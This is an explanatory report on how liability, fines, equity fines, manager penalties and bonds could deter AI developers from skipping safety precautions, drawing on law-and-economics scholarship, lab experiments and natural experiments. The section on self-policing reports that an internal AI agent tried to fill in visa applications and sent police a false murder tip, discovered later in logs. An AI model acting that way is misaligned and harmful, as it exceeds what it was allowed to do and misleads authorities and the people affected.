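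The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) observes that the cap can speed up compensation but does not limit the damage itself. A similar cap for AI would leave victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay the damages a company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. If the developer caused $2 trillion in harm and paid $400 billion, the owner of 1% of its shares would owe $16 billion. Investors who expected to be liable would pay less for shares in a careless developer, and the precaution would be worth up to the full $16 billion a year to them together. But some shareholders could not pay either, and others would be abroad or would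 sell their shares to buyers with no assets to lose.

A parent company is easier to find and usually has more control. Shavell's articles support making it liable if it has assets and can observe the subsidiary's care. If it cannot, the benefit is less certain, and the parent may move its own assets out of reach. (The section "Natural experiments that changed who bears the loss" covers evidence on limited liability and on bonds that companies must post in advance.)

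### Rules in advance and damages for near misses

In a 1984 article, Shavell argued that safety rules work better than liability when injurers could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks. For the hypothetical developer, taking the precaution costs $5 billion and already saves its owners $3.2 billion, so the penalty for breaking a rule that requires it needs to cover only the remaining $1.8 billion. With a 25% chance of a sanction, a fine of $7.2 billion would be enough. That is 18% of the company's cash, though more than three times the EU maximum.

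A rule only works if the regulator knows which precaution to require. It also leaves society to bear the remaining 0.2% risk.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to impose liability before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed a risk of a much larger, uncompensable one, and the award would reflect the larger risk. In the example, the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay by $1.6 trillion, so a 1% annual chance of that harm creates an expected shortfall of $16 billion a year. If a near miss had a 10% chance of happening each year, an award of $160 billion each time would make the company's expected punitive damages equal to that shortfall.

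Suppose the precaution also reduced near misses by four-fifths, from 10% to 2%. The developer would then take it, because it would save the developer $12.8 billion in expected punitive damages and $3.2 billion from avoiding the catastrophe, which together equal the $16 billion saving to society.

But an award of $160 billion is four times the company's cash. If near misses happened ten times a year, $1.6 billion for each would be enough, so the proposal works best where near misses are frequent. It would also need a change in American law or a generous reading of it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, although judges may consider likely harm as well as actual harm.

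In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes the more basic problem that companies might work to eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. A filter that blocked the small failures could save the hypothetical developer up to $16 billion a year and leave the 1% risk unchanged. He answers that the size of an award should depend heavily on how closely the small harm correlates with the large risk. Courts would have to estimate that correlation for a disaster that has never happened.

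### The debate over strict liability

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reported in October that strict liability was winning support after a series of incidents with AI agents. It already applies in many places to people who keep tigers. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, compares training frontier models to blasting and crop dusting, which American courts treat as abnormally dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make these models safe. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must identify something the developer should have done, which is very hard if no one had thought of it at the time.

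Negligence law is somewhat stronger than Weil's argument suggests. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugs had none. A firm can therefore be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. But the court could fault the owner because radios already existed and were cheap compared with the cargo. Weil's argument still holds if the missing precaution is something AI researchers have yet to discover.

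Opponents say strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that a model that creates more value than harm should still be profitable after its developer pays for the harm. That is true only if the developer collects most of the value. A model that speeds up medical research may benefit patients who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit.

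Kahn also objects that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for an accident in a client's hospital software, for example, has some reason to build the software itself. Open-source development might suffer because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor the model's users or withdraw the model, so it would be paying for risks it could no longer control. Weil accepts restrictions on publishing models with dangerous capabilities. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judged the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but said this could change.

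Ball would instead reduce developers' liability. Developers could volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards against lowering standards to attract business. This protection would remove some of the hypothetical developer's current $3.2 billion incentive, so the public would gain only if the inspectors required the precaution.

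Scholars who accept tort liability also disagree about how central it should be. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw it mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulators had proper rules. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil still presented strict liability as the central pillar in February 2026, along with compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. By then, the European Union had abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Kierans and colleagues note.

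The judgment-proof model supports each side of the debate, depending on the size of the harm. For harms up to $400 billion, strict liability makes the hypothetical developer look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. For harms far above that, it gives the developer only a weak reason to spend $5 billion on precautions, so safety has to depend more on rules set in advance. Smaller companies reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. Victims of an insolvent company, such as the chatbot company Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, may collect little under either rule.

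### The deterrence trap and the equity fine

Fines can fail to deter when the amount needed is more than the firm can pay. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this the *deterrence trap*. In his example, a corporation worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. Deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, more than it has. Coffee thought such cases were common because victims of unsafe products or pollution often do not know who harmed them, or that anyone did.

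His remedy was the *equity fine*, which a company pays in newly issued shares. For the skipped 60-day test, the break-even fine was $32 billion, or 80% of the developer's cash. Suppose the developer has a billion shares worth $400 each, and a court orders it to issue 87 million more to a fund for crime victims. The company keeps all its cash and is still worth $400 billion, but each share is now worth about $368. The fund owns 8% of the company, a stake worth $32 billion.

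Coffee thought the main advantage of an equity fine was that it falls on shareholders rather than staff or creditors and leaves the business able to operate. A company that loses 80% of its cash to a fine may dismiss staff, cancel projects or default on its debts, and judges who foresee this hesitate to impose a large fine. An AI developer might also cut spending on safety research. An equity fine also reaches expected profits, and Coffee recommended it particularly for young companies with excellent prospects and little cash, which describes many AI start-ups.

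A successful developer could get much the same result as an equity fine by selling $32 billion of new shares and paying a cash fine with the proceeds. The equity fine matters most when investors would refuse to buy, perhaps because the conviction has frightened them. It can exceed the company's cash, but not its total value. If a disaster destroyed the company, 8% of its shares would be worth nothing, so the equity fine suits breaches that the authorities catch early.

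Shareholders who knew nothing of the breach would lose money. Coffee replies that they lose from any corporate penalty, and that a cash fine may also hurt workers and creditors. In *Crime and the Corporation* (2022), he adds that institutions hold over 70% of the stock of large American public companies and have the votes to replace managers, but he admits that they are so diversified that they gain little from watching any one company. In a start-up, founders, staff and a few large investors may own most of the shares. The loss would hurt them more than it would hurt a diversified institution. Some of them could have prevented the breach, but many junior employees could not have.

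The court also needs a share price. Using the market price after the charges became public would count part of the penalty twice, so Coffee suggested a 30-day average from before the announcement. If the company's shares do not trade, the only price is from its last funding round, which may be badly out of date. The court could order a fixed 8% of the shares, but it would not know whether they were worth $32 billion or twice that.

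The equity fine's effect on control of the company is harder to settle. Coffee wanted managers to fear that a rival would buy the fund's block of shares and use it to take over the company. Founders with special voting rights would have little reason to fear this. A takeover could also give less careful owners control of a powerful model. If a government kept the shares instead, it would profit from the growth of a company it was supposed to restrain. Coffee's plan reduces that conflict by giving the shares to an independent trustee, who would sell them over time because the trustee must diversify. No American legislature has adopted the equity fine, although Scotland and Australia have studied it and drafted legislation.

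### Why managers need their own penalties

So far we have assumed that the developer's owners make every decision. Suppose instead that an executive with $50 million in company shares will earn a $20 million bonus for releasing the model on time. Skipping the test raises the company's value by $8 billion, or 2%, which adds $1 million to the executive's shares. The equity fine would take 8% of those shares, or $4 million, so with a 25% chance of a sanction the expected loss is $1 million. The penalty cancels the shareholders' expected gain, but the executive is still $20 million ahead because of the bonus.

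Penalties that the state imposes on employees, including prison, can add deterrence even when the company itself faces the correct fine. In a separate 1993 article on penalties for employees, Polinsky and Shavell explained that a company can dismiss an employee and perhaps recover some money, but it cannot take more than the employee has, and it cannot imprison anyone. If the company could write perfect contracts and its staff could pay any sum, it would not matter whether the state fined the company or the executive, because the company would adjust pay and penalties until the executive's interests matched its own.

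According to Shavell's 1986 article, the main drawback of using criminal law against people who cannot pay is that prison is expensive for society. Another problem, noted in Coffee's 1981 article, is that responsibility for a corporate decision is often too spread out for a court to single out one culprit. A company may then offer up a junior employee to protect its executives. Coffee favoured prosecuting companies and individuals together, since the same evidence serves for both and each defendant has a reason to inform on the others.

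His 2022 article describes senior managers as the "least deterred constituency" in a company, and the one best able to change how it behaves. He suggested suspending incentive pay for the whole senior team of a convicted company, perhaps after a finding that its compliance systems were poor. The executive in the example would lose the $20 million bonus that made the breach attractive, and colleagues elsewhere in the company would have a reason to object before the release. Some good executives might leave, but Coffee expected few to do so, because much of their skill is specific to one company. (Actual prosecutions appear in "Cases of executive liability".)

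### When a company would rather not look

Heavy corporate penalties can also discourage a company from searching for its own breaches, a problem the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described in 1994. Internal policing prevents some crimes but also produces evidence of the others, so the company may pay more in fines.

A larger fine gives a developer a stronger reason to stop individual breaches, but it can also strengthen the reason not to keep records that would reveal them. Suppose a developer's staff commit ten breaches a year and the authorities discover 10% of them, so the developer expects to pay one fine. Regular internal audits would cut the breaches to six, but the audit records would let the authorities discover half of those, so the developer would expect to pay three fines. Auditing would therefore add $2 million a year to its expected fines if each fine were $1 million, and $2 billion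 if each were $1 billion.

In 1997 Arlen and Kraakman proposed combining high penalties with large reductions for companies that policed themselves, reported what they found and cooperated. If the state charged an audited developer 30% of the normal fine, the audits would lower its total expected fines from 1 full fine to 0.9. The expected fine per breach would still rise from 10% of a full fine to 15%.

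American sentencing guidelines have offered credits of this kind since 1991. In a 2022 article, Coffee nevertheless finds that companies rarely report themselves, and he objects that they receive credit for compliance plans that failed. He would reserve the most lenient settlements for companies that reported the misconduct or whose investigation identified a senior official.

The same difficulty arises with the logs that record what AI agents do. Kahn reported that one of Anthropic's internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company apparently discovered this only when it searched old logs, and it told the governments involved months after the events. A large fine for every incident in the logs, with no reduction for reporting it, would give developers a financial reason not to search them. A separate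 penalty for failing to keep or search the logs would counter this, and an outside auditor with access to them could check whether the developer had done both.

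## Laboratory experiments and surveys of managers

The models in the last two sections assume that people compare the gain from a breach with the penalty they expect. Experimenters can test this by charging for some behaviour and counting how often it happens. Most of their participants are parents and students, and the sums are small, so the experiments are more useful for learning how people react to a penalty than for setting the size of a developer's penalty.

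### The day-care fine

In 1998, some parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, were arriving after the four o'clock closing time, so a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted the late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when a parent was at least ten minutes late, while the other four never charged a fine. The six centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later without explanation, and the counting continued for another four weeks.

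| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In Becker's model, a small fine may achieve little, but it should never make a breach more common. Poor detection cannot explain the result, because teachers routinely wrote down who was late. The size of the fine may be part of the explanation, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parent who came half an hour late paid roughly what a babysitter would have charged.

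One explanation is that parents had felt obligated to the teacher, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. In Cooter's terms, they treated a sanction as a price.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not depend on guilt. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they could not be sure what would happen if they were late too often. The owner might even expel their child. Once she charged 10 shekels, they had reason to think she would do nothing worse. They tested this by coming late more often, saw no stronger reaction and carried on. When the fine ended, they still had no reason to fear a harsher response.

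This second explanation applies more easily to a company, because a company can learn from a weak penalty without feeling guilt. A developer might run a safety test partly because it does not know whether skipping one would bring a prosecution, a ban or nothing. If a statute capped the penalty at $1 million, the developer could worry less, though victims could still sue and legislators could still pass a harsher law after a scandal.

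### Later tests of the day-care result

In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used the study as an example of behavioural economists accepting "intuitive and 'sexy' results" without enough criticism. The researchers then repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, and the managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them to check. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. This time the researchers had records for each family, and the increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

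A French town got the opposite result. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who were late to its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The town had first consulted parents and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and with the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features, but the town introduced them together and had no comparison group, so the figures cannot show which of them mattered. The link to income and the threat of exclusion are the closest to proposals for AI developers, since they resemble a fine based on turnover and the loss of a licence.

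People also predict that a fine would work. In online surveys that described a day-care centre or a tax return, respondents who faced a fine said they would break the rule less often, and they went back to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. The Haifa parents did not become more punctual when fined, and they did not return to their earlier behaviour when the fine ended. This is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how they would respond to a penalty, because respondents are not under the pressures, such as being held up at work, that lead people to break the rule.

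In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance to do a task, and anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Making defaulters compensate the partner did not change average performance, but participants with more concern for others performed worse than they had without the charge, while more selfish ones performed better. When the money went to the experimenter instead, so that it no longer looked like a payment for the partner's trouble, those with more concern for others complied more.

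A fine that a developer pays to the state is closer to that last version, so it is less likely to feel like a purchase. The timing of the charge may also matter. In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) let participants take money from another player and charged them the same amount either before or after they took it. Charging beforehand reduced the total taken, but charging afterwards had no significant effect overall.

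Small fines probably backfire sometimes, but there is no good evidence on how often. The risk for an AI developer would be greatest where staff run a test mainly because they think it is right. A manager who wanted to skip the test could then point out that the law set the cost of doing so at $1 million. A fine well above the gain from skipping it would not have this problem, and Gneezy and Rustichini supposed that no parent would collect a child late if the fine were very large.

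### Fines and leniency in laboratory cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to fix prices instead of competing. Cartels are secret, so nobody can count the ones a law has prevented, but in a laboratory the experimenter sees every agreement.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome act as companies, in pairs, for at least 20 rounds. Each player chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. A player who agreed on 9 and then charged 7 earned 296, while a partner who kept to 9 earned 20. A pair counted as a cartel if both players chose to discuss prices.

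Each participant played under one of four sets of rules. Under the first, cartels were legal. Under the second, the authorities had a 10% chance of detecting a cartel in each round and fined each member 200 points if they did. Members could also report the cartel but still paid the fine. The third added leniency, so a member who reported alone paid nothing. The fourth also gave that member the partner's fine as a reward.

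| Rules | Pairs in a cartel, average round | Average price | Price within cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96% | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Fine | 58% | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Fine with leniency | 26% | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Fine with leniency and a reward | 23% | 4.0 | 5.3 |

A successful cartel brought each member an extra 80 points a round, and the expected fine was 20, so by the arithmetic of the earlier sections the participants should have priced in the fine. Yet the share of pairs in a cartel fell by more than a third. Dislike of risk may explain part of the drop. The instructions may also have contributed, because only participants who could be fined were told that cartels were illegal. Either way, a fine well below the break-even level deterred some people.

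The fine reduced the number of cartels but did not help customers, because the remaining cartels charged more. A regulator that counted only cartels would have called it a success. Members used the threat of reporting to deter each other from cheating on the agreement. When one player did cheat, the other reported the cartel 29% of the time, even though the reporter lost 200 points as well. Bigoni and colleagues tested this explanation in Rome by removing the option to report, and the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

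The reward brought prices down most, but it also gave people a new reason to form cartels. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them, and many had apparently proposed the cartel to betray their partner and collect the money. A reward scheme for staff at AI companies would need some protection against an employee who encourages a breach and then reports it.

A second experiment separated the size of the fine from the chance of detection. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, used the same game with 256 students in Rome. When cartels were legal, about three-quarters of decisions were in favour of discussing prices. The figures under the other rules, which follow from the differences they report, were:

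| Fine and chance of detection per round | Chose to discuss prices, no leniency | Chose to discuss prices, with leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points, 10% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,000 points, 2% | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 points, 0% | 54% | 28% |

The expected fine is 20 points in both of the first two rows, but the large, unlikely fine deterred more people than the small, likely one. This supports Becker's idea of spending less on detection and imposing larger fines, and adds to the case against low legal caps on fines.

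In the bottom row, the authorities never found a cartel unless a member reported it. With leniency, participants were still about as reluctant to discuss prices as when there was a 2% chance of detection. They seem to have feared that their partner would report them. Detection by the authorities mattered more without leniency, when members had no reason to inform because they would have to pay the fine too. Removing the 2% chance then raised the figure by 16 percentage points.

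This result does not transfer directly to AI developers. A cartel needs at least two companies, and each can betray the other, but a developer can skip its own safety test without a partner. Offering the company leniency for confessing would therefore not make it fear betrayal. The people who could betray it are its engineers, contractors and auditors, so a law would have to protect or reward them personally. The experiments did not test such a law, because one student made all the decisions for each company.

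The students also had little at stake. The "large" fine of 1,000 points was worth €5, and they took home about €24 on average. They started with enough points to pay that fine, so the experiment doesn't show how a judgment-proof company behaves.

The results could also depend on the rules for communication. In both experiments the players could exchange only proposed prices, whereas real conspirators can threaten and reassure each other. Brisset and Peterlé (2025) note in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* that the benefit of leniency is less clear in experiments where people can talk freely. Colleagues who have worked together for years may trust each other more than two anonymous students do, and leniency would then frighten them less.

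Another cartel experiment compared different ways of calculating a fine, with the same expected fine in each case. Market prices were highest when the fine was a share of revenue and lowest when it was a share of the overcharge, the amount by which the cartel had raised its price. Cartels were equally common either way. A fine on the overcharge grows as the breach gets worse, so it provides marginal deterrence. The EU's turnover-based maximum provides it only if the Commission sets the actual fine by the seriousness of the breach.

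### Debarment in procurement auctions

Governments can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo (2021) tested this in *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, an experiment at the University of Bonn with 48 participants under each of four sets of rules. In each of 16 rounds, participants in groups of four bid for a contract that went to the lowest bidder. Two bidders in each group had low costs and could secretly agree not to compete. The other two had high costs and could not join the agreement.

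When there was no penalty, the low-cost bidders chose to collude 92% of the time. Under the other three rules, the authorities had a 50% chance of catching bidders who colluded. A three-round exclusion reduced collusion to 58%, and a six-round exclusion reduced it to 23%. The fourth group faced a fine of 24 points, which Cerrone and colleagues set to equal the profit a bidder lost in a three-round exclusion. Collusion in that group was 48%, not significantly different from the rate under the three-round exclusion.

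In the laboratory, debarment deterred no better than a fine of the same cost. The participants did not seem to find exclusion especially shameful or frightening. Any advantage outside the laboratory would have to come from the size of the loss, since a long exclusion from a large market can cost a company years of profits. Debarment is therefore a weak threat to a developer that sells little to governments.

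Because the short exclusion deterred less, the authorities had to use it more often, and the low-cost bidders were absent from 27% of all rounds, compared with 7% under the long exclusion. The remaining bidders then raised their prices, and the contract was less likely to go to whoever could do the work most cheaply. A government that debarred one of the few frontier developers could face the same problem.

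That favours a long debarment, which the government would seldom have to use. But the threat has to be believable. In Bonn the computer excluded every bidder it caught, while a real government might hesitate to exclude a supplier it relied on. (The section "Cases of licence revocation, growth caps and debarment" covers what governments have done.)

### What managers say

Criminologists have tried to study company decisions more closely by asking people in business about hypothetical offences. For a 1996 article, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business-school respondents stories about managers considering crimes such as price-fixing, bribery or breaching pollution rules. They asked the respondents how likely they would be to do the same, and varied details of the stories to see which ones changed the answers.

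Respondents who thought an act seriously wrong were unwilling to commit it, almost regardless of the costs and benefits. Those with weaker moral objections were less willing when they expected legal penalties or disapproval from people they knew. Kornhauser and colleagues found a similar division in the laboratory, where a charge improved the behaviour of the more selfish participants. A penalty for a developer is therefore most useful against executives who see little wrong with skipping a test, and it should be large enough to deter them.

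Simpson and several colleagues also published a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence in 2014 and an article in 2016 with Natalie Schell-Busey as lead author. Across the 58 studies combined in the article, legal penalties alone had no statistically significant average effect on offending. Only combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and advice on how to comply, had a significant effect.

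This is more discouraging for single penalties than the cartel experiments are. Part of the difference may be that the laboratory experiments already include much of the rest of the combination. Participants know the rule, the fine and the exact chance of detection, and the computer always collects the fine. Companies may know none of these things, and may doubt that anyone will check. An average across many kinds of penalty also cannot rule out that a very large penalty has a strong effect.

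In a survey published in 2007 by the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, businesses ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent and the disqualification of directors second, both above fines. This fits the earlier argument that managers need penalties of their own. The laboratory experiments offer little evidence either way, because the student playing the company was also its manager and owner.

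The ranking also may not predict how managers would behave. Most managers in a general business survey have probably never had a serious chance to join a cartel, and they risk nothing by telling a researcher that prison is frightening. How much they fear a penalty also depends on how likely they think it is. A manager may fear prison most and still take the risk if managers in the industry are rarely imprisoned.

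A company might be able to offset some of this fear with higher pay. Fonseca, Gonçalves and Pinho (2022) point out that if managers face personal penalties for collusion, a company that wants them to collude should have to pay them more. In the earlier example, the developer could raise the executive's bonus from $20 million to $200 million and still keep nearly all of the $8 billion gain from skipping the test. The developer might then price in a personal fine of $50 million like any other fine, but some executives would not accept a real chance of prison at any salary.

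## Natural experiments that changed who bears the loss

In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange, such as a court ruling, changes the rules for some companies but not for similar ones. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any new difference between them is the effect of the rule change.

Unlike the experiments with students, these studies examine decisions by real companies and managers with a lot of money at stake. They test the main prediction of the judgment-proof model, that a company takes less care when others will bear its worst losses.

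### Parent companies and toxic waste

Under Superfund, the American law on toxic sites, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make whoever owned or operated a site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which can bankrupt a small subsidiary. Until 1998, whether the parent company had to pay depended on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary for fraud.

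In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court set a narrow national rule. A parent company that has not abused the corporate form now pays only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where the ruling reduced parents' liability, about half the total, with plants in regions that already had a narrow rule. They used the EPA's register of toxic releases for 1994 to 2003, which covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of about three plants each. They mainly compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemical, so neither a parent's financial problems nor a new rule on one chemical should distort the result. In the five years after the ruling, releases into the ground rose 5% to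 9% in the affected regions relative to the others.

Several further results fit the judgment-proof model. Plants without a parent company showed no increase. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, which fits because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, from an average of 4.3%, perhaps because parents left them with less money. The share prices of the parents with the most plants in the affected regions rose by roughly 1% around the date of the Supreme Court hearing.

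A company can pollute more because it produces more or because it spends less on preventing pollution. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in production or employment, but they found that plants became 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes to cut pollution, for example by modifying equipment. The plants kept up other measures, such as better record-keeping. Cleaner equipment is mostly a fixed cost, so a plant that does without it saves money but has no new reason to increase output.

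Part of that fall might have happened anyway, because plants in the affected regions started from a higher rate. In 1997 they were making these improvements for 7.7% of the chemicals they reported, against 6.1% at the other plants.

The figure for emissions has a more serious weakness. Well over four-fifths of the records show no release into the ground, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. On that scale, a rise from zero to one pound counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,001 pounds. The 5% to 9% is the change relative to the average value on this scale, and the change in pounds could be quite different.

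Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the emissions calculations on the same data. They prefer Poisson regression, which models the average number of pounds emitted directly and can handle zeros.

| Method | Records used | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of one plus pounds, all records | 501,259 | +0.047 | 0.014 |
| Log of one plus pounds, without plants that always reported zero | 182,454 | +0.118 | 0.046 |
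| Log of pounds, positive releases only | 61,510 | +0.119 | 0.078 |
| Poisson regression | 182,454 | −0.050 | 0.138 |

The Poisson estimate is a fall of about 5%, but its margin of error runs from a 27% fall to a 25% rise. That range is too wide to tell whether total pounds fell or rose, so the estimate doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Poisson regression may not be the right method either. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) found that it can perform poorly when data contain many zeros and their spread varies with their average. The best method varied across the paper's financial datasets, which did not include the *Bestfoods* data.

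The evidence on prevention is more reliable than the evidence on emissions because each record shows only whether a plant made an improvement, so the problem with logarithms does not arise.

### Moving hazardous work into small firms

*Bestfoods* made existing subsidiaries more effective at protecting their parent companies from liability. A company can also protect itself by handing its dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets. This is most tempting when the harm appears late. Asbestos, for instance, can cause cancer decades after a worker inhales it, and by then the employer may have closed.

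In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for attempts to escape liability in the growth of small American companies. Liability for slow-developing diseases had expanded in the early 1970s, and they linked this change to small corporations entering risky sectors faster. They estimated that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

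That is a very large effect, and the design is weaker than Akey and Appel's. It compares dangerous sectors with safer ones, and other things changed in dangerous sectors in the same years. For example, the federal government began inspecting workplaces for safety in 1971, which could also have led large companies to outsource hazardous tasks. Counting new companies by sector also does not show that they took over work from any particular large firm.

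Later research on large companies points the other way. In a 2011 article, Todd Gormley and David Matsa studied what companies did after scientists identified a chemical in their workplaces as a cause of cancer. On average, these companies bought large, unrelated businesses with healthy cash flows. A company trying to become judgment-proof would do the opposite, since each purchase gave future claimants more to collect from. Akey and Appel cite the article as evidence against the idea that firms in danger shift their risks to others.

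Both findings can be true, because new small firms may take on hazardous work while established companies protect themselves by growing. Managers whose jobs and savings depend on a company usually want it to survive, even if its diversified shareholders would do better by letting one part fail. Companies do have an incentive to use thinly capitalized subsidiaries, but the 20% estimate is not a good guide to how many would do so.

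### Bonds for oil and gas wells in Texas

An oil well can leak into groundwater if it isn't plugged when it runs dry. An operator that has sold the oil and spent the money may go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the well. A 2001 Texas law tried to prevent this by requiring operators to arrange financial security in advance. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, accepts a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit. With a bond, a private company charges the operator a premium and promises to pay the state if the operator fails to.

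The premium reflects the operator's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association. A careless operator with little money therefore pays more or cannot find anyone to back it. Because it pays the premium before any damage occurs, it can no longer escape the whole cost through bankruptcy.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to track the rule's effects. Operators renewed their licences in different months, so the rule reached some earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their safety. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small companies, which were also more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut their oil output by about 4%, while the largest fifth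 did not change theirs.

Environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms. Most of the production they gave up continued in Texas under larger firms with better records. The production that stopped came from high-cost wells, where Boomhower thought the cost to society might have exceeded the benefit.

This is stronger evidence than the emissions result from *Bestfoods*, because output, exits and environmental damage all moved as the judgment-proof model predicts. It is less useful for setting the size of a bond. Texas bases the amount mainly on the number of wells, requiring $25,000 for up to ten, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. That provides $2,500 per well for an operator with ten wells but only $250 per well for one with 1,000, far less than it costs to plug a well. Small bonds can push out operators that nobody will back, but they leave the state exposed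 to most of the plugging costs when a large operator fails.

Large operators do fail, particularly when falling oil prices put many in trouble at once. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reported that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year during the pandemic, leaving many wells abandoned. Virginia Palacios, who ran a group that monitors the commission, expected taxpayers to pay for plugging them.

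### Bankers with less to lose

Companies bear the loss in the Texas and *Bestfoods* cases. The best evidence on what happens when the people who run a company bear the loss comes from nineteenth-century banks, and it relies on differences in when the bankers married.

Under the older law in New England, much of what a wife owned became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. The states then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterward. Suppose two bankers each had $20,000 and each married a woman with $20,000. If their banks failed, the one who married before the law could lose $40,000, while the one who married after it could lose $20,000.

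Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks run by these two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits when a depression came in 1873.

The comparison between bankers who married before and after the laws is the most direct evidence that personal exposure changes how somebody runs a company. The laws did not change the bank's own liability, only how much of the family's wealth a manager could lose. The bankers who married later were probably younger, and younger bankers may take more risks, but age alone would not easily explain why Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen most. People also choose when and whom to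 marry, so the two groups may have differed in ways that no record shows.

Bankers had personal wealth at risk partly because of *double liability*. When an American national bank failed, its shareholders lost their shares and could also owe creditors up to the shares' face value, so the owner of a $100 share might have to pay another $100. Many states had the same rule for the banks they chartered and others did not, so the two groups of banks can be compared. Congress and the states mostly abolished double liability after the banking collapse of the 1930s.

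Benjamin Esty found in a 1998 article that banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them when their finances worsened. The second result matters because the judgment-proof model predicts that companies close to failure will behave most recklessly.

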